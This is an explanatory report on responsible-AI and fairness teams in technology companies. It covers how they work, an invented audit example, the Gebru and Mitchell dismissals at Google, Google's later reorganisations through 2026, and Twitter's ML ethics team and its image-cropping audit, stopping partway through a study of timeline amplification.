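# Responsible-AI and fairness teams in technology companies, and why they are cut

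## What responsible-AI teams do and who works in them

A responsible-AI team works to find and reduce the harms that its own company's AI systems do to people, such as discrimination, exclusion and loss of privacy. Companies have given these teams many names, including AI ethics, fairness and accountability, but the work is much the same under each, and "responsible AI" is the umbrella term.

### How the teams arose

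Most large technology companies took up this work around 2018. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of the people who do it, begins its search in that year for this reason. The industry's reputation was falling fast, and the Financial Times chose "techlash" as the word that best summed up 2018 (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*). Facebook was facing the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users, Congress was calling executives to testify, and employees were protesting. According to a seminar notice from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, companies hired ethics staff after employees and the public raised grievances including automated warfare, disinformation, and racial and gender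 disparities.

*Owning ethics*, a study based on interviews with 17 people in well-known companies, called the new hires "ethics owners". In corporate speech, the owner of a project oversees it across several divisions but is not solely responsible for it. Critics soon called the whole effort "ethics washing", meaning that companies advertised a concern for fairness but did not act on it.

Responsible-AI teams grew partly out of public pressure and partly out of work that employees had started voluntarily. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteering time outside their official jobs, and 14 were working alone. In several companies, management set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

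The work has since become more formal. In studies from before 2023, Deng and colleagues mostly found fairness checks that individual advocates improvised or that companies ran after a public embarrassment. Later studies describe dedicated posts and in-house testing procedures. The evidence comes largely from interviews, and 130 of the 161 papers they reviewed include participants from the United States, so the trend may not hold everywhere. The occupation was becoming more established even as companies cut several of its best-known teams.

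### What they produce

Much of what responsible-AI teams produce is documentation and software. Staff write model cards, which are short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works, and datasheets, which describe the data behind it. They write design guidance, such as Google's People + AI Guidebook, and checklists that product teams can adapt. They also build or maintain toolkits for measuring bias, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, both of which are public. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), an interview study of 26 responsible-AI professionals in the United States, also lists red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find out how it fails.

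In a launch review, the team examines a product before release and recommends changes, or occasionally recommends that the company not use AI for the feature at all. Ali and colleagues found that product teams often asked for this review after they had trained the model and shortly before the deadline, when a serious change meant a delay. Their interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

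Some staff also publish research, often at academic conferences on fairness and accountability. Their work helps the company gain credibility and attract recruits, but it also means the company pays people to write publicly about the faults of technology it sells.

The fairness audit is a responsible-AI team's most characteristic product, and a hypothetical example shows what is in dispute when a team runs one. A payments company has built a classifier that gives each account a fraud score and locks accounts that score above a threshold. Before launch, the responsible-AI team runs the classifier on old accounts that the company already knows were fraudulent or legitimate, and separates the results for two groups of customers.

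| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest accounts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest accounts locked by mistake | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Fraudulent accounts | 800 | 200 |
| Fraudulent accounts caught | 720 | 180 |
| Share of fraud caught | 90% | 90% |

The false-positive rate is the number of honest accounts locked by mistake divided by all honest accounts. For the two groups together it is 320 out of 12,000, or about 2.7%, which might not raise concern. But an honest customer in group B is three times as likely to lose access to their money as one in group A. If the team had compared only the share of fraud caught, it would have found no difference between the groups. The choice of measure therefore matters, and Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners do not understand the differences between the measures in the toolkits they use.

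Suppose the company now has two options. The first is to raise the threshold, which reduces mistaken locks to 100 in group A (1%) and 50 in group B (2.5%). This lets 170 more honest customers keep their accounts and narrows the gap between the groups without closing it, but the classifier then catches 820 of the 1,000 frauds instead of 900. The second is to postpone the launch by two months, collect more examples from group B and retrain the classifier. The team recommends the delay. The product manager, who is responsible for the launch date, chooses the higher threshold and plans the retraining for the next quarter.

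The manager cannot tell from the arithmetic how large a gap is acceptable, but engineers ask for a number. One of the practitioners Ali and colleagues interviewed recalled that the usual response to a fairness toolkit was "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer or legal standard. Real audits are also more complicated than this one because companies frequently do not know which group a customer belongs to. Some of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used language, region or zip code as a stand-in.

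### Who does the work, and where they sit

The fullest list of occupations comes from Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*. They analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022, interviewed 14 people who held such jobs, and drew up an ontology of seven occupations that lists the duties and skills for each.

| Occupation | Postings | Interviewees | Main work |
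|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Research on fairness, explainability, privacy, safety |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Impact assessments, advice on policy |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Testing models for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Tools and workflows for such tests |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Bringing the practices into product development |
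| Director | 4 | 2 | Company-wide strategy |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interpreting and applying laws and policies |

Deng and colleagues' review describes this ontology as including design. Design is marginal in the original data, which include a single posting for a user-experience designer among the "emerging" roles, though Deng and colleagues cite later studies that found designers and user-experience researchers in dedicated responsible-AI posts. Auditors have no separate row either. Companies expect data scientists to know how to audit a model, and outside consultancies sell audits as a service. Philosophers work in management as well as research. Most of the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied a non-technical subject such as philosophy, media studies or policy, although the postings for managers mainly asked for technical degrees. The sample is small and covers only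 English-language material from North America and Europe, so the counts give only a rough picture of what employers wanted at the time.

Where responsible-AI staff work in the company matters about as much as what they studied. Some belong to a central team outside the product groups that advises or reviews many of them. Others are embedded in one product group and report to its managers.

A former member of a central team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had its own engineers, designers and product managers, "but we didn't have a product", so it had to find products to work on. Central teams vary in how much they can require of others. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes central teams that supply toolkits, templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central governance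 teams with more authority, for instance at the consultancy PwC, that decide which AI ideas the company should pursue. A central team can compare products and hold them to one standard, but it is far from the settings in which each product is used. Moss and Metcalf write in *Ethics Owners* (2020) that the industry is good at solutions that scale, while ethical harms are tied to highly specific contexts.

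Staff embedded in product teams are closer to the context and hear about new features earlier, but they are less independent. Practitioners in this position told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their work in the team's standard measures, such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Lowering the false-positive rate for one group of people may not change any of these.

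Outsiders easily confuse responsible AI with trust and safety, a neighbouring profession that deals with abuse by users, content rules and moderation. In the invented payments company, trust and safety would pursue the fraudsters, while the responsible-AI team would ask whom the fraud classifier locks out by mistake. The two fields overlap, and some people who do responsible-AI work sit in trust-and-safety departments. But Ahlawat and colleagues note that many trust-and-safety professionals do no AI ethics work, and they recruited only those whose jobs centred on it. A company reported to have laid off trust-and-safety staff may therefore still have its responsible-AI team, and vice versa.

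### Two definitions of safety

People who work on "AI safety" may mean different things by the term. Under the harm-reduction definition, safety means reducing harms to people from systems in use, such as bias, exclusion, privacy loss and abuse. Ali and colleagues define computing ethics similarly, as principles, standards and processes that seek to prevent harm from computing technologies, and they include security and privacy along with fairness. A company that starts from the harm-reduction definition hires roughly the people in the table of occupations. It needs researchers to measure errors across groups, social scientists to study how a product affects its users, and policy specialists who know discrimination and privacy law. They get their evidence mainly from existing products and the people who use them.

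Under the catastrophic-risk definition, safety means preventing very large harms from highly capable systems, such as loss of human control or misuse that causes mass casualties. Most of these harms have not occurred, so staff have to infer from experiments on current models what later ones might do. Companies that use this definition therefore look for machine-learning researchers who study alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They also look for engineers who can test for dangerous capabilities, and experts in fields such as biology and cybersecurity who can judge the results.

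The two definitions are compatible. A team of the first kind might test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect, while a team of the second kind might test whether the same chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. Both would use red teaming. The two kinds of work also overlap in the job market, where Rismani and Moon's category of technical researchers covers fairness and explainability as well as safety and alignment. But a company can staff one kind of work and neglect the other, and outsiders may not be able to tell from the team's name which it has chosen.

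### Four ways a company loses a team

News reports tend to call any loss of such a team a "cut", but the word covers at least four different events. In a dismissal, the company ends a named person's employment over conduct or conflict, and the rest of the team may carry on with the same budget. In a layoff, the company ends jobs to save money or reorganise, not because the employees did anything wrong, and it usually loses the capacity to do the work as well. In a dispersal, the company dissolves the team and moves its members to other teams, possibly without anyone becoming unemployed. Finally, a company may keep the team but weaken its position, for example by placing it under an executive with less influence or removing its say over launches. This weakening can produce what organisation scholars call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's public policies or formal structures and what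 its staff do day to day.

How a company cuts its responsible-AI team affects what one can infer about its motives. A dismissal suggests a conflict over something specific, though the two sides may well disagree about what it was. A layoff that takes a tenth of every department suggests very little about the company's attitude to responsible AI, but one that takes the whole responsible-AI team and a tenth of everyone else suggests more. Dispersal is the hardest to interpret because the team no longer exists, but the company has kept its staff and moved them closer to the products.

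They also affect what the public learns. Layoffs show up in headcounts, and a dismissed researcher can speak to the press. But layoff figures don't show when a company disperses a team, and if it moves the team lower in the organisation chart, that may stay unknown until a former member describes it. The known cases probably understate how often teams are dispersed or demoted.

Whether a team is laid off or dispersed also affects how much of its work continues. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff depend on relationships they build one person at a time, and that frequent reorganisations break them. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. This is one intern's experience of ordinary reorganisation, so it is only indirect evidence about dispersal, but dispersal should disrupt relationships in a similar way. In the payments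 company, laying off the responsible-AI team would leave nobody to run the audit. After a dispersal, a former member might run the same audit from the fraud group, perhaps earlier in development than before. She would report the 6% to the manager responsible for the launch date, who would now also write her performance review.

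## Google: the Ethical AI dismissals and the reorganisations to 2026

Google's Ethical AI team was a small research group inside Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI laboratory. Margaret Mitchell set it up in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead the next year. Mitchell led the proposal for model cards and Gebru led the one for datasheets, both of which are standard tools of responsible AI. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published an audit of commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The products they tested misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 35% of darker-skinned women.

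Ethical AI was a central team, whose members published research and advised product groups.

### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

The dispute began over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which learn from huge libraries of text to predict which words are likely to go together. Gebru wrote it with four other Google scientists, according to Fortune (2020), and with the linguist Emily Bender and her doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major, both from the University of Washington. Google already used one of these models in parts of its search results, according to a separate Fortune article (2020), and several companies were building larger ones. Gebru and her co-authors asked whether anyone had properly weighed the costs of making the models bigger.

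One concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the energy used to train large language models. The paper cited earlier research that estimated the emissions from training one large model, including an automated search for its best design, at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It added that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit little, since nobody was building comparable models for the languages of the Maldives or Sudan.

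Most of the argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerned the training data. Even a very large collection of internet text is unrepresentative, because some people post far more than others. The paper gave the example of Reddit, a discussion site that developers used to select training text. A 2016 survey had found that 67% of its American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make this worse, because deleting every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities also removes pages on which gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Once a collection is too big to document, nobody can say what is in it or trace a biased output back to its source.

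"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model strings together sequences of words according to how often they occurred together in its training data, without reference to what they mean. The model is a "parrot" because it repeats and "stochastic" because chance affects its output. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they assume that someone meant something by fluent text, so they may trust output that doesn't deserve it. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

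"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers consider the environmental impact and financial cost of a language model before they start building it, spend more on choosing and documenting data, and put more effort into research that does not depend on ever larger models. It does not ask companies to stop building language models. The paper is a critical review of other people's findings, with no new experiment, so a reviewer could fairly ask whether it covered the right literature. Its concerns fall under the harm-reduction definition of safety, and one of the systems they applied to was part of Google's main product.

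### Gebru's exit

Google requires employees to put papers through internal review before publishing them. Neither side disputes that someone at Google approved this paper for submission to a conference in autumn 2020, or that managers later asked Gebru to withdraw it. They disagree about whether the approval was proper, why managers made the request, and how her employment ended.

Gebru gave her version in an email to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it, along with an email to staff from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice, where a senior manager told her to retract the paper by the following week. She wrote that she learned of the objections to it only when a manager read to her from a confidential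 document, and that nobody would tell her who had written the document. Her complaint was also about race and gender. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference" and, according to DatacenterDynamics, urged them to think about how to put pressure on the company from outside.

Gebru had already written separately to Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research. Google had asked Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it, Vice reported. She offered to remove her name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for future research. If it refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team could cope.

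Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately. Google cut off Gebru's email account before she returned from holiday, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Gebru posted part of the reply on Twitter. In it, Google said it was bringing her departure date forward because her email to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

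Dean's email to staff is the fullest statement of Google's side. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although the company requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Reviewers from several parts of the company then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said the authors had discussed the environmental cost of large models and their bias but had passed over later work on making models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias. VentureBeat quoted what he wrote about Gebru's departure: "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." He also objected to her telling hundreds of colleagues to stop their work on diversity, and asked them to continue it.

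The criticism about energy was partly valid. In a reanalysis that Dean co-wrote the following year, Google researchers calculated that the automated search behind the 284-tonne figure had emitted about 1/88 as much, because it ran on efficient hardware and at a smaller scale than the original estimate assumed. But authors normally answer such an objection by adding references and a paragraph of discussion, and the conference's own referees accepted the paper. A gap in the literature review does not explain why managers wanted the whole paper withdrawn, or why they would not say who had objected.

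The dispute over the two-week rule is harder to settle. Gebru's team replied to Dean in a blog post that the company applied its review policy "unevenly" and in a discriminatory way, according to the news report *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apology Timnit Gebru exit* (2020). Dean could be right about what the rule said and the team right about how Google used it, if managers usually let late papers through and enforced the rule only when a paper criticised the company's own technology. Google has not published figures on how often it made other authors withdraw late papers, which would help show whether this happened.

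This report counts Timnit Gebru's departure as a dismissal, though Google has never accepted the word. She had said she would leave if Google did not meet a condition, and had asked to discuss a date. Google refused the condition and took her offer to leave as effective, but it set a date she had not offered and said it did so because of her email.

Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review, as had a larger number of people outside the company. AI News (2021) reported that David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, had resigned in protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff within the week for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised among them, but he did not say that the company had been wrong to end her employment.

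The paper appeared in March 2021 with four names on it. According to a note in the published version, it is the work of seven people, some of whom removed their names because their employer required it.

### Mitchell's firing

Mitchell co-wrote the paper and stayed on the published author list under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". After December she criticised the company openly. In a statement she sent to Google's press office and later published, she argued that the same racism and sexism that AI systems absorb from their data had played a part in Gebru's firing.

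In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her work account. The company said its security systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with several outside accounts. According to press reports at the time, she had used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of Google mistreating Gebru. On 19 February, according to Fortune (2021), she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. The company said a review of her conduct had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

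Both statements could be true. Someone who collects evidence of discrimination from a company's email system may well break its data rules, and the company may enforce those rules more eagerly against a critic than against other people. Google did not publish its review, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the violations were or how it usually handles similar ones. Its stated reasons were unrelated to her research.

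On the same day, Google told staff what changes it would make after its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not disclose the findings. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company would start grading executives on workforce diversity goals and hire more human-resources staff. Dean apologised to employees for how he had handled her departure.

The events of 2020 and 2021 were a conflict over research and authority, not a cost cut. Google ended the employment of two people, and the rest of their team kept their posts. Neither side mentioned money as a reason. Google's parent, Alphabet, grew from about 119,000 employees to about 135,000 in 2020, and its first mass layoff was two years away. The two sides fought over who decides whether a researcher may publish criticism of technology that the company sells, and whether she may know who made the decision. Money did matter indirectly.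 MIT Technology Review reported that many leading researchers in AI ethics believed Google had pushed Gebru out because her findings were inconvenient for a central line of its research and perhaps for its profits. Nobody has produced a document that proves this motive, and Google denies it. But a company that wants to protect a product might act in the same way however much money it had.

### Croak's organisation and the promise of 200 staff

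The day before Google fired Mitchell, it announced that Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering with a long record in internet telephony, would lead its research on responsible AI. Press reports said she would oversee about ten teams, including Ethical AI. Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, later put the number at five or six, perhaps because she counted teams differently. The change removed Kacholia from Ethical AI's chain of command, as the team had demanded in December.

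The reorganisation also took the team away from Samy Bengio, the senior Brain researcher who had managed Gebru and publicly supported her. He resigned in April 2021. His farewell message to colleagues did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, so the link between his resignation and their dismissals is inferred from the timing and his earlier statements.

In May, Croak said at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 people and increase their funding over the coming years. She gave no timetable or budget. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a mass walkout of Google employees in 2018, said the company was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

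In June 2022, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* reported that Google had declined to give a timetable or any figures for the change in headcount and funding. Croak said in a statement that the company was continuing to expand its responsible-AI teams and increase its investment in them. Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." The plan had looked to her more like marketing. She had left in February 2022 with Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the same team, to join the institute that Gebru had founded.

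Hanna was a critic of the company and had left four months earlier, so her account is not conclusive evidence of the headcount. Google had the number and would not release it. Even with the number, the comparison might have been difficult. Doshi told Tech Brew that the company had moved its accessibility team out of the organisation, and that researchers who worked on fairness in particular fields, such as image recognition, sat outside it, as did related product, legal and policy staff. A company can make a department larger or smaller by redrawing its boundary, without hiring or losing anyone. One can conclude only that Google announced a target of 200 and then did not show that it had met it.

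Former staff also doubted the original dispute had been resolved. After the two dismissals, Google reportedly told its researchers it would set clear rules for reviewing papers on "sensitive topics", such as bias in its own products. Hanna said Croak had encouraged the team to continue its research, but the approval process remained arduous. She called the process "arbitrary" because a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got. Google would not say whether it had changed anything.

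Doshi, by contrast, said that bringing the teams under one leadership had made their work more visible to senior management and had made it easier for them to agree on goals. As an example, she said the organisation was building software to produce model cards more or less automatically across the company. This is a gain for documentation, and it does not depend on anyone's permission to publish. But Baker thought the company was steering staff towards pure research and away from concrete changes to products. He said that "if they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could", and that more money or a better organisation chart would not change who held power.

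### Product reviews that product teams could decline

Croak's organisation belonged to Google Research, while Search, Ads and YouTube were separate divisions. Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in the organisation, told Tech Brew that those divisions were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get an ethics review from his colleagues. The staff had to persuade a product group that ethics would improve its product, and if they failed, the group went ahead without them.

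Google had just put Lemoine on leave when he gave this account, and days later he became famous for claiming that one of its chatbots was sentient. He still thought that the company was "heading in the right direction" on this subject. He named YouTube and Safe Search as exceptions that did ask for reviews, because they hear from customers when something goes wrong. His account matches what practitioners at other companies told Rakova and colleagues about having to justify their work using the measures that product teams already use.

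The organisation therefore had most influence where a product group already had a reason to worry about harm. A group whose mistakes did not produce complaints had less reason to ask for a review. In the invented payments company, the fraud team would notice a problem if honest customers in group B had long exchanges with the help desk, but it might never seek a review if those customers took their money elsewhere.

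Google had a second group, the Responsible Innovation team, whose main job was to review projects. Led by Jen Gennai, it checked them against the AI Principles, commitments the company published in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme. Its record is better than Lemoine's description of his own organisation might suggest. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news report from early 2024, the team stopped the release of AI image generators and of voice-synthesis software that people could have used to make deepfakes.

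But most project teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation either, whereas every project at Google must undergo a privacy review, according to the same report. Gennai argued for her team's work much as Lemoine's colleagues did, by telling product groups that an early review prevents expensive mistakes later. So Google could make reviews compulsory, but for harms other than privacy it mostly relied on persuasion, although the reviewers could sometimes block a launch once a project reached them.

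### From Research to DeepMind to global affairs

Google moved the staff who did this work several times after 2022. The table also includes the 2021 reorganisation and the first move of Responsible Innovation because later changes partly reversed them.

| When | Staff | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ethical AI and other research teams | Separate teams in Google Research | One organisation under Croak, still in Research |
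| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Its earlier place in the company | Compliance unit of global affairs |
| By early 2024 | Responsible Innovation | Global affairs | Split up |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 responsibility staff | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

In its annual report on the AI Principles, Google described the 2022 move as a step towards "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some members of the team feared that moving to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, would let the company's interests in those areas influence their judgements.

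The evidence for the split in early 2024 comes mainly from the news report, but a company statement fits it. Google announced that April, in a blog post about a wider reorganisation titled *Building for our AI future*, that it had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety department, where it was spending more on testing AI systems. The post does not name Responsible Innovation, but it shows that Google was moving responsible-AI work into trust and safety, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how many people still work on fairness.

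In 2024 Google also moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. It had announced in April 2023 that it would form Google DeepMind by combining Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had owned since 2014. The Responsible AI teams, which had grown up around a Brain research group, at first stayed in Google Research. Google wrote in the April 2024 post that it was moving them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) gave the same account of the transfer.

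This was a sensible answer to the complaint that Lemoine and Baker had made two years before. By 2024 many of Google's products relied on a few large models, and a team working next to the people who train those models can affect all of the products at once. DeepMind also had a formal review body. The laboratory's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president for responsibility Helen King, that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. As members of the laboratory, responsible-AI staff could take objections to a nearby body that included senior people.

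On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced a new leadership structure for DeepMind. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, moved from chief executive to chairman. Within minutes, news broke that Jeff Dean and several other prominent researchers were leaving Google. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London wondered whether power was shifting to Google's headquarters in California.

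Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that the responsibility staff were to move again, having seen the internal email that announced the change. According to Drecksler's (2026) summary of her article, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, a unit of roughly 90 people would move from DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES (2026), in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, described the move as part of a wider reorganisation due in early September.

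The unit's work covers both definitions of safety. Its staff study the psychological effects of chatbots on their users and test whether Google's models could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The unit is therefore not simply the Ethical AI team under a new name. It is also unclear how many of the 90 came from Google Research in 2024 and how many were already at DeepMind.

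Staff told their managers that the change would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, and the company refused some of those requests. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower support organisation Blueprint for Free Speech, described the same fears, including that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together makes them better placed to shape safety across its models and products.

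Google's reply has some merit. Reviewers who report to the head of a laboratory depend on someone who wants to release the next model, and a separate division could in principle give them more freedom to object. A team that serves the whole company can also hold Search and YouTube to the same standard as Gemini. But global affairs staff argue to governments that Google's products are safe and should be lightly regulated, so a colleague who finds that a new model is dangerous makes their work harder. Google also said in 2024 that it was moving such staff because they needed to be near the models. It has not explained publicly why they need this less in 2026, when the models are much more capable.

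Google is keeping the team together in the 2026 move, with no layoffs. Whether the move weakens the team depends on arrangements that the company has not described, most importantly whether members will still see a model early in training, whether they can delay a release, and whether the council at DeepMind will still hear their objections.

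## Twitter: the machine-learning ethics team cut in November 2022

Twitter laid off all but one member of its responsible-AI team about a week after Elon Musk bought the company. The team, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META), was unrelated to Facebook's parent company, Meta. In its last two years, the team audited Twitter's algorithms, and the company published unflattering results.

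### From research to products

The ML Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META) was a central team inside Cortex, Twitter's machine-learning organisation, and existed before its best-known leader joined. Luca Belli, a mathematician by training, co-founded the team and led its research, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Luca Belli*. The job advertisement *Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)* described the team's work as combining machine learning, social science, policy, law and user research, and asked for a director who could balance fairness against business requirements.

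Rumman Chowdhury took that post in February 2021. She had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture and then founded a start-up, Parity AI, to help companies audit their models. Rappler reported that in April Twitter announced a company-wide "Responsible ML" initiative led by META and promised to publish several analyses, starting with an audit of image cropping for racial and gender bias. The Next Web noted that Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired two months earlier, praised the approach.

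Chowdhury wanted the team to change products. In a June 2021 interview with Tech Brew, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, she said she would be disappointed if her job were only to publish papers, because academics could do that as well. She had written a questionnaire that sorted Twitter's models into high, medium and low risk based on their owners' answers. META would then test the models with the people who ran them. Her colleagues were building tools and training so that engineers could check their own models. A later job advertisement, *META Red Team Lead*, was for someone to run standard assessments and write an annual report on model risk.

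She described META's role as that of "trusted consultants", which suggests that it advised product teams but did not decide what they launched. Its influence therefore depended heavily on executives' support. Chowdhury said that one thing she had looked for before joining was access to leadership, and that META regularly met some of the company's most senior people.

### The image-cropping audit

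Twitter showed photo previews in fixed shapes, so its software had to choose which part of each photo to show. A model trained on records of where people look gave each point a saliency score, a prediction of how strongly that point would draw the eye. The software then cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it picked a light-skinned face over a dark-skinned one. Others complained that it cropped to women's bodies instead of their heads.

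Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested both complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records gender and ethnicity, and sorted them into four groups, ranging in size from 213 white women to 1,348 Black men. For each of the six pairs of groups, they drew one picture at random from each group, put the two side by side, and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair.

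The standard was demographic parity, under which the crop should focus on each group in about half of its comparisons. It focused on white women in 63.5% of their comparisons with Black men, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Black men were therefore about 0.57 times as likely as white women to be the focus, compared with a ratio of 1 under parity. Overall, the model favoured women over men strongly and white people over Black people less strongly.

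In a second test, Yee and colleagues scored each picture separately and then compared the scores. The preference for white men reversed and the preference for white women shrank, but the preference for women over men remained. One possible reason for the change on race is that most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more when two pictures are joined. In an informal test by a Twitter user, with 92 trials on a white background, the cropping algorithm had favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues called the background explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the disparity.

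They found little support for the complaint about women's bodies. In a sample of 100 pictures per gender, at most three crops missed the head, usually because a number on a sports jersey or a badge had scored highly. The sample was small, and they said a larger study could measure the effect better.

The audit also identified a flaw in how the software used the scores. The software always chose the highest-scoring point, so even a tiny difference between two faces' scores determined which one the preview showed. If a thousand people posted the same group photograph, all thousand previews would show the same person. Yee and colleagues called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical operation that picks the largest value.

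Twitter's researchers recommended that the company stop using saliency-based cropping altogether. A fairness measure can show whether the algorithm favors two groups equally often, but not whether people wanted their pictures cropped that way. Even an algorithm that treated both groups equally would have made that choice for the user.

Gizmodo (2022) later wrote that Twitter gave up automated cropping after META found evidence of racial bias, but the order of events makes the team's influence harder to judge. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that senior managers had committed to fixing the problem in October 2020, before she arrived, and had introduced a prototype without the algorithm before META published its audit. The prototype showed photographs of standard proportions whole and cropped others at the centre. But Yee and colleagues had collected their data by November 2020, so managers may have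 seen early results when they designed the replacement. Public complaints started the process, and the audit provided a measurement of the bias and an argument for removing the algorithm instead of adjusting it.

Twitter also released the audit's code. In issue 250 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2021) wrote that companies very rarely acknowledge such a problem and publish a serious technical analysis of it. As an earlier example, he cited IBM's response to the 2018 face-analysis audit by Buolamwini and Gebru.

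### The bias bounty

In the summer of 2021 Twitter invited the public to look for further faults in the same cropping model and paid the winners. Security departments have long run "bug bounties", which reward outsiders who report a weakness before someone exploits it. Chowdhury, who had trained as an ethical hacker, applied the method to bias and presented the results at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

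Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that the winning entry showed the model favoured faces that were slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm tone. The second and third entries showed that it disfavoured people with white or grey hair and preferred English to Arabic script in images.

META's own audit could not have found most of this, because it compared only four groups defined by race and gender. Auditors must choose in advance which groups to compare, and outsiders with other experiences may think of different ones. The bounty was fairly safe for Twitter because the company was already replacing the model. Inviting outsiders to attack the system that ranks everyone's posts would have been riskier.

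### Left and right on the home timeline

META's most politically sensitive study concerned Twitter's ranking of the home timeline. When Twitter began ordering the timeline by predicted relevance in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users, who continued to see posts from accounts they followed, newest first. This control group eventually included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

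The study defined amplification as the extra reach that posts gained from ranking. A value of 0% means a user with the ranked timeline was just as likely to see a group's posts as a user without it, and 100% means twice as likely. It measured this for 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, counting only users in each legislator's own country.

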